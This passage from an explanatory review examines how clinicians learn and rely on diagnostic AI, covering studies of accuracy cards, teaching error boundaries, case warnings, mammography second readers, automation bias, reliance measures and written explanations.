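In a 2019 study of 21 pathologists, Cai and colleagues produced guidelines on what clinicians want to know about an AI before they work with it (described in Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*). The study helped inspire the "human-AI card" that Mozannar, Lee and colleagues gave to volunteers in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). The card describes the model's inputs and outputs, its training data and what its developers trained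 it to do. It also gives the average accuracy of the model and of people, and the model's accuracy on subgroups where it does better or worse than average.

One version of the card was for a model that detects traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. It listed the model's accuracy as 78% overall, 83% on images without cars, 86% on images without traffic lights and 62% on images with one to four traffic lights. A user can apply the figure for images without cars, because cars are usually visible. The last two figures are much less useful, since the user doesn't yet know whether the image contains a traffic light.

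Some medical subgroups, such as the molecular subtypes of breast cancer, have the same problem. Spiculated masses and amorphous calcifications are better categories for a card because the radiologist can recognise them on the image. Serrated polyps fall in between, because their appearance gives the doctor a clue but the pathologist makes the final diagnosis.

### Which error boundaries people can learn

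Some models fail in ways that are easier to learn than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* with an online game in which players decided whether objects on a production line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. Players earned 4 cents if they accepted a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents if they accepted a wrong one. They could also press a button to get the right answer, but they earned nothing for that object. The players had no way to judge the objects themselves, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

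If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting its answer earns an average of

4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents,

which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. Players therefore had to find the kinds of object on which Marvin was reliable enough.

Bansal and colleagues varied three things:

- **Simplicity.** Marvin might fail on one kind of object, such as small circles, or on two unrelated kinds. Players scored higher when one rule covered all the errors.
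- **Consistency.** Marvin might fail on every small circle or only on most of them, and it might also make occasional errors elsewhere.
- **Number of features.** Objects could differ in only a few visible ways, such as shape, size and colour, or in more. Extra features generally lowered players' scores because there were more possible patterns to consider.

Even a simple pattern took time to learn. In one game, Marvin failed on all small circles. One player first learned to reject small red circles, then small blue ones, and only later realised that colour did not matter. The player made most of their mistakes in the first 45 rounds.

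Players' choices improved over time when Marvin's errors were all on one kind of object, even if it was sometimes right about that kind. But when it failed on 85% of that kind and 15% of everything else, only about half of players made the best choice, and they hardly improved. Players also had much less to gain from learning the pattern in the second case, which may explain part of the difference. Accepting Marvin's answer on the other objects earned 4 cents each time when it never failed on them, but an average of only 1 cent when it failed on 15%.

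Real diagnostic models are closer to this harder version. In the Strasbourg mammography study by Sossavi and colleagues, some of the AI's marks on masses were wrong and some on microcalcifications were right, so a radiologist would see exceptions to any rule about lesion type. If people find such a pattern hard to work out for themselves, there is a stronger case for teaching it explicitly.

Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones, so their results probably overstate how well people learn. The game is also only one setting, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect people who work with AI.

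Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choosing between models consider how easily users can learn each model's errors. A slightly less accurate model may lead to better decisions if its users can tell when to overrule it. They also recommend that updates avoid new errors on cases where users have learned to trust the model. They cite earlier work in which a more accurate version made the combined performance of people and AI worse because it failed on cases the previous version had handled correctly.

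Teaching materials can go out of date when a product is updated. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers changes to AI devices that manufacturers plan and agree with the agency in advance. A hospital that teaches its staff where a product fails would need to check after each update that its teaching is still accurate, both overall and for each lesion type.

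### Choosing cases to teach with

A hospital could teach clinicians with cases that show where a model does well or badly, but it would need to choose them carefully. The 2021 method by Mozannar and colleagues does this in five steps:

1. For each case in a collection with known answers, work out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. This gives the best choice for that case: rely on the AI or decide alone.
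2. Estimate what the person would do without any teaching.
3. Treat each case as a possible lesson, and assume that someone who learns from it will make the same choice on all sufficiently similar cases.
4. Pick the case, and the range of similar cases around it, that would prevent the most errors. In the strictest version, the best choice must be the same for every case in that range.
5. Add the case to the course and repeat until there are enough lessons.

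Picking one case at a time may not produce the best possible course, but Mozannar and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse it can be. For the strictest version,

error after the course ≤ 0.63 × error after the best course + 0.37 × error with no course.

If people get 20% of cases wrong without teaching and 10% wrong after the best possible course, they would get at most 13.7% wrong after this one. The guarantee applies only to the cases used to build the course, and only if people learn as the method assumes.

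The method also requires data on where people go wrong. In one set of simulations, untaught learners were 16.7 percentage points less accurate than if they had made the best choice every time. A course of 30 cases cut this gap to 6.4 points, but only to 13.5 points when the researchers replaced the data on people's errors with random values. A hospital would therefore need to measure its clinicians' errors as well as the model's, as in the audit that Amoei and colleagues propose.

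Mozannar and colleagues then tested the method on online workers who answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI was always right on some of the 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty workers trained on nine questions. After answering each one, they saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, looked at two contrasting examples and wrote down what they had learned. They then answered 15 new questions, choosing each time whether to give their own answer or use the AI's without seeing it.

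Only 25 of the 50 people wrote down the right lessons, such as that the AI was good or bad at a particular topic. Some of the others drew lessons that were too broad, for example that the AI was "good at people" when it was good at musicians. This is disappointing, since no real model has such a clear error boundary. A course based on an older way of choosing examples did worse, with only 14 of 50 people drawing the right lessons.

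Workers who took the new course scored 58.2 on a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones. A group with no course scored 57.6, although they had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Among workers who took the course, those who drew the right lessons scored 62.8 and the rest scored 53.5. The lessons may not have caused this difference, because careful workers would probably do better on both the course and the test. Even workers who drew the right lessons often failed to follow them.

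### Writing the rules for the learner

Since half the workers had drawn the wrong lessons, the researchers next tried giving people the lessons in plain language. In the 2023 study, Mozannar and colleagues first recorded how well people did a task alone and when they chose to rely on the AI. A program then looked for groups of similar cases in which people would make fewer errors if they relied on the AI more, or less, than they usually did. Each group had to contain enough cases to be worth teaching, and the same choice had to be right for most of them.

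A language model wrote a description of each group from 15 examples inside it and 5 outside. The program tested this description by finding a case outside the group that matched it well and a case inside that matched it badly. The language model used both cases to revise the description, and the process repeated. One group contained images of empty highways at night. The first description left out that the roads were empty, because the image captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After two rounds of correction, the description specified uncongested roads.

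Learners tried one case from each group and found out whether they and the AI had been right. They then read the rule for the group, saw more examples and compared the AI's accuracy with people's on such cases. At the end, they repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

The first test used the blurred photographs of roads, with about 50 volunteers in each group. The results were as follows.

| Who made the decision | Accuracy |
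|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with AI, no course | 77.2% |
| People with AI, practice cases without written rules | 80.4% |
| People with AI, full course | 82.6% |
| People with AI, full course and reminders during the test | 79.9% |
| People with AI, reminders only | 81.4% |

People who took the full course were 5.4 percentage points more accurate than those who used the AI without a course, a statistically significant difference. They were also 2.2 points more accurate than people who were given practice cases without written rules, but that difference was not statistically significant (95% interval about −1.5 to 5.9). Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the full course's gain was not just due to familiarity with the task, because practice without the rules did not produce a significant improvement. But the direct comparison is too imprecise to show how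 much the written rules added.

In a second test, people answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Accuracy was 74.4% with the course and 75.0% without it. Mozannar and colleagues suggest the course may not have helped because the model was much more accurate than people working alone (73% compared with 53%) and its explanations often made clear when an answer was uncertain. A course may therefore be more useful when people and the AI are about equally accurate overall but good at different cases.

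Everyone who used the AI in these tests saw the human-AI card, whether or not they took the course. The results therefore show what the course added to the card's table of accuracy figures, but not whether the table itself helped.

### Warnings beside individual cases

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) came closer to testing whether accuracy figures by lesion type help, although none of its tasks was medical. The researchers asked 225 online workers to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. For each task, one group worked without AI. A second used an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. A third used the same AI with the same description, but also saw a warning when a case was of a type the AI often got wrong. The warning gave the AI's accuracy on that type or how often it confused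 two categories.

Each person judged 30 cases. The researchers made up the AI's answers, which were right for 19 of the 20 ordinary cases but only two of the five cases in one weak group and one of the five in another. In the bird task, the weak groups were two similar species of wren and two similar species of woodpecker.

People who had the AI and the warnings were significantly more accurate than people without AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images. To isolate the effect of the warnings, we need to compare people who used the AI with and without them. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between these two groups in any of the three tasks. But with only about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

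The warnings helped most clearly with woodpeckers. People could tell the two species apart without AI, but the AI's wrong answers misled them. Those who saw the warnings did better, apparently because the warnings led them to rely on their own judgement. Warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the fake reviews that the AI often got wrong. There were only two possible answers, so people could have been right four times out of five by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer whenever the 20% warning appeared. They either did not realise this or were unwilling to do it.

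A warning about where a model fails is most useful when the clinician has a better way to decide. A radiologist who learns that a model raises many false alarms on amorphous calcifications can compare the image with earlier mammograms. If she learns that it misses cancers hidden by dense tissue, it may be sensible to order an ultrasound scan, since she may be no better than the model at seeing them on the mammogram.

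Cabrera and colleagues recommend that such warnings be short, suggest what to do and cover only common or serious errors. People start to ignore warnings that appear too often. The warnings in this study appeared next to the relevant case, so nobody had to remember them. After a training course, a clinician would have to recognise the lesion type and recall the right rule, unless the software displayed it.

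### Giving doctors overall accuracy figures

In *Are GP Residents Taking Prior Information on AI Accuracy into Account* (Schulz, Zwaan and colleagues, 2026), 83 doctors training in general practice judged whether skin lesions in 50 photographs were benign or malignant. For each lesion, they gave a diagnosis, saw a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI and decided whether to change their answer. The researchers described the AI as more accurate for one half of the photographs than for the other, but the suggestions were equally accurate in both halves.

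The stated accuracy did not significantly affect how much the doctors relied on the suggestions or how often the doctors were right, but it did affect their confidence. On a scale from 1 to 10, average confidence rose from 6.81 without AI to 7.05 with the supposedly better AI. The rise to 6.89 with the supposedly worse AI was not significant. Telling doctors that a model is highly accurate may therefore raise their confidence without improving their accuracy.

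The doctors could tell correct suggestions from wrong ones to some extent. Their odds of switching to the AI's answer were about twice as high when it was correct, so a doctor who accepted 20% of wrong suggestions would accept about 33% of correct ones. The stated accuracy could not have helped them do this, because it was the same for every lesion within each half. They must have used something about the individual case, such as the lesion's appearance or their doubts about their first diagnosis.

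This experiment tested whether doctors respond to an accuracy figure. It could not show whether responding would help them, because the difference in accuracy between the two AIs was invented. A doctor who trusted the "better" one more would have been acting on false information.

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues had eight radiologists look for significant cancers on 75 prostate MRI scans, first alone and then with an AI model's result. At least 30 days later, each radiologist received a summary of the accuracy, sensitivity and specificity they had achieved with and without the AI, and of the AI's own figures. They had to answer a question about the summary before they could continue. They then read 100 scans, including 50 from the first round.

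On the 50 repeated scans, the radiologists' accuracy with AI was 65.7% before the feedback and 64.7% after it. The AI alone was right on 70.0%. In the second round, the radiologists also saw the AI's result before making their own diagnosis, so the study can't separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of seeing the result first. Together, the two changes did not significantly improve accuracy.

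The results also show why overall figures have limited value. In the first round, the radiologists with AI were right on 66% of the 75 scans and the AI alone on 69%. A radiologist who learned from the summary to trust the AI more could have gained about 3 percentage points by following it every time. But either the AI or the radiologist's first answer was right on 81% of the scans, so a radiologist who always knew which to believe would have reached that accuracy. Nobody could do this perfectly, but radiologists have much more to gain from knowing when to trust the AI than from trusting it more on every case.

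In a survey after the second round, the radiologists said the model performed poorly on lesions in the transition zone, the inner part of the prostate. The feedback gave no results by zone, so they could not check this impression. They also rated the model's accuracy at only 2.1 out of 5 on average, even though the first round had shown it to be more accurate than they were. If they had formed their opinion from memorable errors in one part of the prostate, an overall accuracy figure would have done little to correct it.

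### General warnings about a model's limitations

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether people judge a skin-lesion model more accurately if they first learn about its limitations. They gave 418 adults from the UK general public one of five introductions to the model. One had no examples. Three showed predictions in which the model was confident, unsure, or one of each. The fifth also showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the model's result a great deal.

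Each person then saw the model's predictions for 15 lesions, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. They rated how far they trusted each prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers compared these ratings with several measures of the model's performance.

Examples alone had little effect, whether they showed the model at its best or its worst. The warning about altered photographs affected how people rated individual predictions, but inconsistently. Compared with the introduction without examples, it significantly affected the calibration of trust ratings on three of six performance measures, and of accuracy estimates on four of six. It had no clear effect on people's general trust in the system after the researchers adjusted for their initial trust.

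Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Differences between the five sets of 15 cases explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated people's trust was, and the introductions explained only about 3% more. But the model's accuracy also varied between the sets, which makes this comparison less informative. Suppose everyone rates their trust at 70 out of 100. People whose model was right on 70% of cases would look perfectly calibrated, while those whose model was right on 50% would be off by 20 points. The sets would seem to have a large effect even if nobody had noticed any difference between them.

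The trust ratings themselves give a fairer comparison. The sets explained about 6% of the variation in the ratings and the introductions explained about a further 5%, so their effects were similar in size.

People's calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, but they had little chance to learn because they never found out the correct diagnoses. The warning was also too general to help them decide which predictions to doubt. It explained that small changes in a photograph could affect the result, but did not identify which lesions the model tended to get wrong.

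### What a lesson about lesion types might contain

None of these experiments taught clinicians how accurate a diagnostic model was on each type of lesion. The nearest clinical example is the Strasbourg mammography study, whose readers received a summary of the software's typical failures. Overall figures and general warnings don't help a clinician decide which cases to treat differently, so their failure is weak evidence against more specific teaching.

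The experiments suggest that a useful lesson would have only a few rules, based on features the clinician can see before knowing the diagnosis. Each rule would suggest an action and cover both the presence and the absence of an AI mark. The table shows what such a lesson might say for Lunit's mammography software, using the results of Woo, Martiniussen and their colleagues described earlier.

| What the radiologist sees | If the software marks it | If the software doesn't mark it |
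|---|---|---|
| Spiculated mass | Very unlikely to be a false alarm | Biopsy it anyway |
| Fine specks that vary in shape or form lines | Unlikely to be a false alarm | Biopsy them anyway |
| Amorphous specks | Often a false alarm, so compare with earlier images | Judge them by their appearance and any change |
| Architectural distortion | Take the mark seriously | Do not be reassured |

This is only an illustration. Some of the rules are based on a handful of cases, and a hospital would need to check them against its own patients and software version. The table also can't help with a cancer that neither the radiologist nor the software has noticed.

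A trial could randomly assign radiologists either to receive this kind of lesson or to be told the software's overall accuracy, then ask both groups to read the same mammograms with the same AI results. If the lesson worked, the radiologists who received it would follow more of the correct marks on masses and reject more of the false marks on amorphous specks than the other group. The researchers should report reliance separately for each lesion type, since an increase on one type could cancel out a decrease on another in the overall figure.

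The trial should also include exceptions to the rules, such as the spiculated mass that Lunit's software missed. In the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people who saw warnings on the types of case the AI handled poorly tended to rely on it more for the other types. Radiologists who learn that a model is weak on calcifications might check its results on masses less carefully and miss more of its rare errors there.

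## Which AI errors do clinicians catch, and which do they follow?

Radiologists catch some kinds of AI error much more often than others. In the Strasbourg mammography study, they rejected 63% of the software's false alarms on large, harmless calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. Studies disagree on whether clinicians in general follow AI too much or too little. In one experiment, dermatologists kept their own wrong answer in nine out of ten cases where switching to the AI's answer would have corrected it. In another, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how skilled the participants were, when they saw the AI's answer and how the researchers measured reliance.

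### Second readers in Strasbourg

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. Sossavi and colleagues tested replacing the first radiologist with AI, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader, either one of five radiologists or the commercial AI product Breast-SlimView, drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then read every case as second readers. They could keep, remove or add boxes, and their decision was final. All the first readers' boxes looked alike. The researchers chose at random whether a second reader saw boxes from the AI or from a radiologist, and whether to disclose the source.

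The team set the AI's threshold so that it would find about as many cancers as the radiologists did. The table shows the results before and after the second reading. (The study's abstract presents the AI-first results after second reading as the AI's own.)

| First reader | Stage | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Alone | 83.6% | 71.5% |
| AI | After second reading | 85.2% | 79.5% |
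| Radiologist | Alone | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| Radiologist | After second reading | 90.7% | 83.6% |

Second readers removed many of the AI's false alarms, but the AI had raised so many that final accuracy was still lower when it read first (80.8%) than when it did not (85.0%).

After controlling for whether the first reader had been right, the team also found that the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had gone first. Sossavi and colleagues conclude that radiologists scrutinise AI's readings more closely than a colleague's. However, the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Of its 304 false marks, 33 were on macrocalcifications, large calcium deposits that are usually harmless, and 23 were on tissue in which two expert reviewers saw nothing abnormal. Also, in about half of the readings, the second reader didn't know whether the boxes came from AI.

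### Which false alarms they rejected

The second readers' success depended heavily on what the AI had marked. The counts below include a false alarm more than once if several readers saw it.

| False alarm on | Times shown | Times rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Macrocalcifications | 46 | 29 (63%) |
| Microcalcifications | 177 | 81 (46%) |
| Masses | 42 | 9 (21%) |

The gap between masses and microcalcifications is probably not due to chance. The 95% Wilson intervals are 12% to 36% for masses and 39% to 53% for microcalcifications, although the true uncertainty is somewhat greater because several readers judged the same marks. A likely reason is that many harmless calcifications look harmless on a mammogram, whereas radiologists often need ultrasound or a biopsy to tell a benign mass from a malignant one. The readers also had no earlier mammograms, which might have shown that a mass had not changed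 for years.

A low rejection rate can be appropriate when most of the AI's marks are correct. In this sample, about three quarters of its marks on masses were cancers, so a radiologist who could not tell the true marks from the false ones would make the fewest errors by keeping them all. Only 16 of its 121 marks on microcalcifications were cancers, so the same radiologist would do best to reject all of those, but the readers kept more than half of the false ones. If every error counts equally, they trusted the AI too much on microcalcifications, even though they caught more of its errors there than on masses.

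But errors don't count equally, and 16 in 121 is a 13% chance of cancer, well above the 2% at which BI-RADS recommends a biopsy. The readers therefore had good reason to keep marks they were unsure about. In ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer, fewer marks would justify that caution. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that, with cancer at a realistic 0.6%, these readers would have called back 208 women per 1,000 for further tests with AI first and 168 with a radiologist first. Real programmes call back far fewer, so the readers were probably more cautious than usual because the sample had a large share of cancers and they had no earlier images.

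### Correct marks that they dismissed

The second readers also removed 13 correct marks, all made by the AI, and so missed cancers that the first reader had found. Most were on small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 mm, and none was on a typical cluster of calcifications.

The final sensitivity was lower with AI first because of these dismissals. Each half of the study included about 184 readings of a breast with cancer, so 13 dismissals lowered sensitivity by about 7 percentage points. Without them, the final sensitivity with AI first would have been about 92%, slightly higher than with a radiologist first.

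Distrust of AI can't fully explain the dismissals, because six of the 13 occurred when the reader did not know where the mark had come from. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that subtle lesions, badly fitting boxes and too many false alarms may all have contributed. In one of their examples, the AI had correctly marked a cancer in one breast and raised a false alarm in the other. A reader who has just recognised a false mark may be more likely to dismiss a true one in the same patient.

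### Knowing who went first

Second readers corrected the first reader in 19.1% of readings when they knew who had gone first and in 13.6% when they did not. These percentages match 84 and 60 corrections in 440 readings each, so they are shares of all readings, not of the first reader's errors. The readings include some in which a radiologist had gone first, so the result isn't evidence that the label "AI" in particular made the second readers more careful, although the abstract describes it that way.

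Knowing the source made the odds of a correct final decision 1.42 times as high (95% interval 1.14 to 1.78), so the extra corrections were not just changes to first readings that had been right.

### When the AI marks nothing

A false alarm draws the radiologist's attention to the place where the AI is wrong, but a missed cancer does not. In the Strasbourg study, second readers rejected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) from AI and human first readers combined. They found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%), though some of the rest may have been impossible to see.

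AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag a cancer. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little checking. Some of the radiologists probably never looked at the lesion closely enough to weigh it against the lack of an AI mark. A radiologist who is sceptical of the AI's marks may therefore still be misled when the AI leaves a cancer unmarked.

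### Measuring reliance

Researchers can count over-reliance (misuse) and under-reliance (disuse) if they ask clinicians for a diagnosis before and after showing them the AI's answer.

Suppose a dermatologist judges whether 100 lesions are benign or malignant and then sees what the AI concluded. In 20 cases she was wrong and the AI is right, and she switches to its answer in 5 of them. In another 10 cases she was right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her own answer in 8. In the other 70 cases they agreed, so those cases don't enter the calculation. Her scores are

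relative AI reliance = 5/20 = 25%

relative self-reliance = 8/10 = 80%.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance need to be read together. A doctor who never changed her mind would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second, while one who always followed the AI would score the reverse. One who switched in a random 30% of disagreements would score 30% and 70%. The scores therefore add up to more than 100% only if a doctor switches more often when the AI is right than when it is wrong. The dermatologist in the example switches in 25% of disagreements where the AI is right and 20% of those where it is wrong, so her scores add up to just 105%.

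### Doctors who follow AI too little

*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, 2025) reports an experiment in which 223 dermatologists each rated 24 photographs of skin lesions on a slider from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant". After each rating, they saw a simulated AI's answer, which was right in 19 of the 24 cases, and could move the slider again.

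The dermatologists corrected 139 of the 1,384 mistakes they could have fixed by following the AI, a relative AI reliance of 10%. They kept their correct answer in 487 of the 569 cases where the AI contradicted it, a relative self-reliance of 86%. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, but it would have been 79% if they had copied the AI every time.

The two scores add up to slightly less than 100%. The dermatologists switched in 10% of the cases where switching would help, but gave up a correct answer in 14% of the cases where the AI was wrong. They were generally cautious about AI advice, but these figures don't suggest that they could tell good advice from bad. Küper reaches a more favourable conclusion because, on average, participants moved the slider very slightly further towards correct advice than towards wrong advice.

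Two features of the experiment may have made the dermatologists look worse at telling right AI advice from wrong than they were. First, the scoring counted any slider position from 41 to 60 as wrong. A doctor who moved from 65 to 55 therefore lost a correct answer without changing sides, while a doctor who started on the wrong side had to cross the whole middle band to gain one. Second, the cases in which the AI was wrong were harder, even though the researchers had picked them at random. Before seeing the AI's advice, the dermatologists were right in 51% of those cases and 67% of the others. Doctors are probably easier to sway when they are unsure of a diagnosis.

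In the six experiments that Cabitza and colleagues pooled, clinicians switched 28% of the time when the AI contradicted their first answer, and under-reliance was again more common than over-reliance. The pooled ratios imply that clinicians who were initially wrong switched to correct advice roughly a third of the time (relative AI reliance), and that those who were initially right kept their answer against incorrect advice a little over 80% of the time (relative self-reliance). They were therefore clearly more likely to switch when the AI was right than when it was wrong, and they did better than the dermatologists. The trainee general practitioners studied by Schulz and colleagues also switched more readily towards correct advice.

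How often clinicians switched to the AI's answer varied widely between the six experiments. Radiologists reading knee scans switched in 13% of disagreements, while orthopaedic specialists looking for spinal fractures switched in 44%, even though the AI was less accurate than they were on average. The spinal study had only seven participants and 12 images, so the difference may partly reflect who took part.

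### Doctors who follow AI too much

Older experiments raised more concern about over-reliance. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in 2023 by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, examined how radiologists responded to suggestions from a supposed AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. According to Health Imaging, 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms with its help. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists chose the correct category only 24.8% of the time and very experienced ones 45.5%. The very experienced group's score was more than 36 percentage points lower than when the suggestion was correct.

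Experience evidently gave some protection, but not much. The drop is the difference between cases with correct suggestions and cases with wrong ones, so part of it may reflect help from the correct suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories also differ only by degree, so a radiologist may accept a suggested category one step from her own without feeling that she has changed her diagnosis.

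In *Human-computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) similarly found that good AI support for diagnosing skin lesions especially helped less experienced clinicians, but faulty AI misled clinicians at every level, including experts. Clinicians using the system on a mobile device did better when it showed a probability for each possible diagnosis than when it showed similar images from a database.

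Both experiments are old, and today's products are more accurate, so clinicians see fewer wrong suggestions. But they won't necessarily catch a larger share of them, because they may check less carefully if the software is nearly always right.

### Written explanations and expertise

Many developers add explanations to an AI's answer in the hope that users will notice when it is wrong. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested four ways of presenting a result. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model now several generations old, wrote the explanations. It received the prediction and gave reasons for it, so when the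 prediction was wrong, its explanation supported the wrong answer.

In the first experiment, 623 members of the public tried to tell melanomas from moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right on 10. Its help raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the effect depended on whether the AI was right.

| What participants saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
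| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. They produced the largest overall gain only because this AI was right 83% of the time. By these figures, a written explanation is better than a bare prediction if the AI is right in more than about 58% of cases, and worse below that. Explanations that help in tests on common lesions could therefore do harm on a lesion type the model diagnoses poorly.

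In one example, the AI called an unusual mole a melanoma and cited its mismatched halves in the explanation. The halves did not match, but that did not make the lesion a melanoma. People without medical training could confirm the mismatch in the photograph but would have no way of knowing that the diagnosis was wrong.

#### Were the doctors really more resistant?

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin condition in each photograph without a list of options. Working alone, they put the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases. AI help raised that by 21.5 percentage points, and the AI's wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' training protected them from the AI's errors. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician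 already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a non-expert uses the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

That is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The doctors started at 11.5% accuracy, so even if they had adopted every wrong prediction, their accuracy on those cases could have fallen by only about 11 points, assuming the cases were no easier than the rest. The public started at nearly 70%, so their accuracy could have fallen much more.

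The study's measure of deference has a similar weakness. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, but each doctor saw only two or three such cases. A doctor with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the AI would still get them all wrong, and so count as deferential, about three quarters of the time. Because the definition selects less skilled people, it casts doubt on the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw the AI's advice. The team also found more deference among 320 medical students than among the doctors on the same task, but lower skill could explain some of that difference too.

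Written explanations appeared to raise the doctors' accuracy the least. The gain was 17.7 points, about 8 fewer than with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Written explanations did make the doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. An explanation may therefore help a doctor decide when to ask for a second opinion, even if it doesn't lead her to the right diagnosis.

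### Seeing the AI's answer first

Clinicians who see the AI's answer before forming their own may give it too much weight because they saw it first, which is called anchoring. Xu and colleagues tested this by showing half of the participants the AI's result when they first assessed each case, then having them reconsider the case with the result hidden. The other participants first decided alone and then saw the result.

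Seeing the AI's diagnosis first made no clear difference to final accuracy in either experiment. For the doctors, the estimated effect was −2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −9 to +5. The share of participants who counted as deferential was usually higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Among doctors, the largest increase was 19 percentage points, in the group that saw written explanations. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, but the accuracy results alone would not justify the extra step.

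*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports a different pattern in 82 written cases of hormone disorders. Five junior specialists diagnosed the cases alone and then reviewed the answers of PULSE, an AI system. Three other junior specialists and three less experienced residents could use PULSE from the start.

| | Correct first diagnosis | Correlation with PULSE |
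|---|---|---|
| Specialists who saw PULSE second | 48–56% | 0.72–0.88 |
| Specialists who saw PULSE at once | 45–60% | 0.29–0.60 |
| Residents who saw PULSE at once | 49–62% | 0.39–0.75 |

Doctors who saw the AI's answer from the start did about as well as those who saw it after studying the case, but their answers resembled the AI's less. Anchoring would have made them resemble it more. Doctors who had already studied the case may have given the AI's answer more weight because it was the only new information they had. Those who saw it from the start were still reading the patient's history and may have treated it as one clue among many.

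PULSE alone was right in 57% of cases and the junior specialists alone in 35%, so they had good reason to agree with it often, and a high correlation isn't necessarily a fault. But none of the five who saw PULSE's answer second did better than PULSE alone, while some of those who saw it at once did. The groups were small and made up of different doctors, so the study can't show that the order caused these differences. Its cases were also long written records, and a mammogram or a photograph of a mole gives doctors much less to work through before an AI's answer influences them.

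### Differences between individuals

Average reliance on AI can hide large differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days on their own and 15.7 days when they saw an AI model's predictions. The model's own average error was 9.4 days. On average, the clinicians agreed with the model 70% of the time, but two agreed every time and another in only 29% of cases.

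The team then added explanations, which compared parts of each image with images the model had learned from. The average error fell slightly, to 14.3 days, but the change was not statistically significant and some participants got worse. One went from agreeing with the model about half the time to agreeing almost always, while another went from 97% agreement to 69%.

None of the participant characteristics recorded beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit from the explanations. But with only ten participants, the researchers could have detected only a very strong correlation (about 0.63 or more). Participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved.

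The larger study of dermatologists gives a better idea of which traits matter. Those who generally trusted technology reported more trust in the AI and followed it more. More experienced dermatologists trusted and followed it less. Enjoying technology, feeling in control of it and liking difficult mental tasks made no clear difference.

Neither trust nor experience made the dermatologists better at telling right advice from wrong. Those who trusted the AI more followed more of both its correct and its wrong advice, while those with more experience followed less of both. The AI's benefit also did not differ significantly with experience. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points among dermatologists with up to five years' experience and by 1.1 points among the rest. A hospital that tries to raise or lower its doctors' overall trust in AI should therefore expect to reduce one kind of error but increase the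 other.

### Legal pressure to agree

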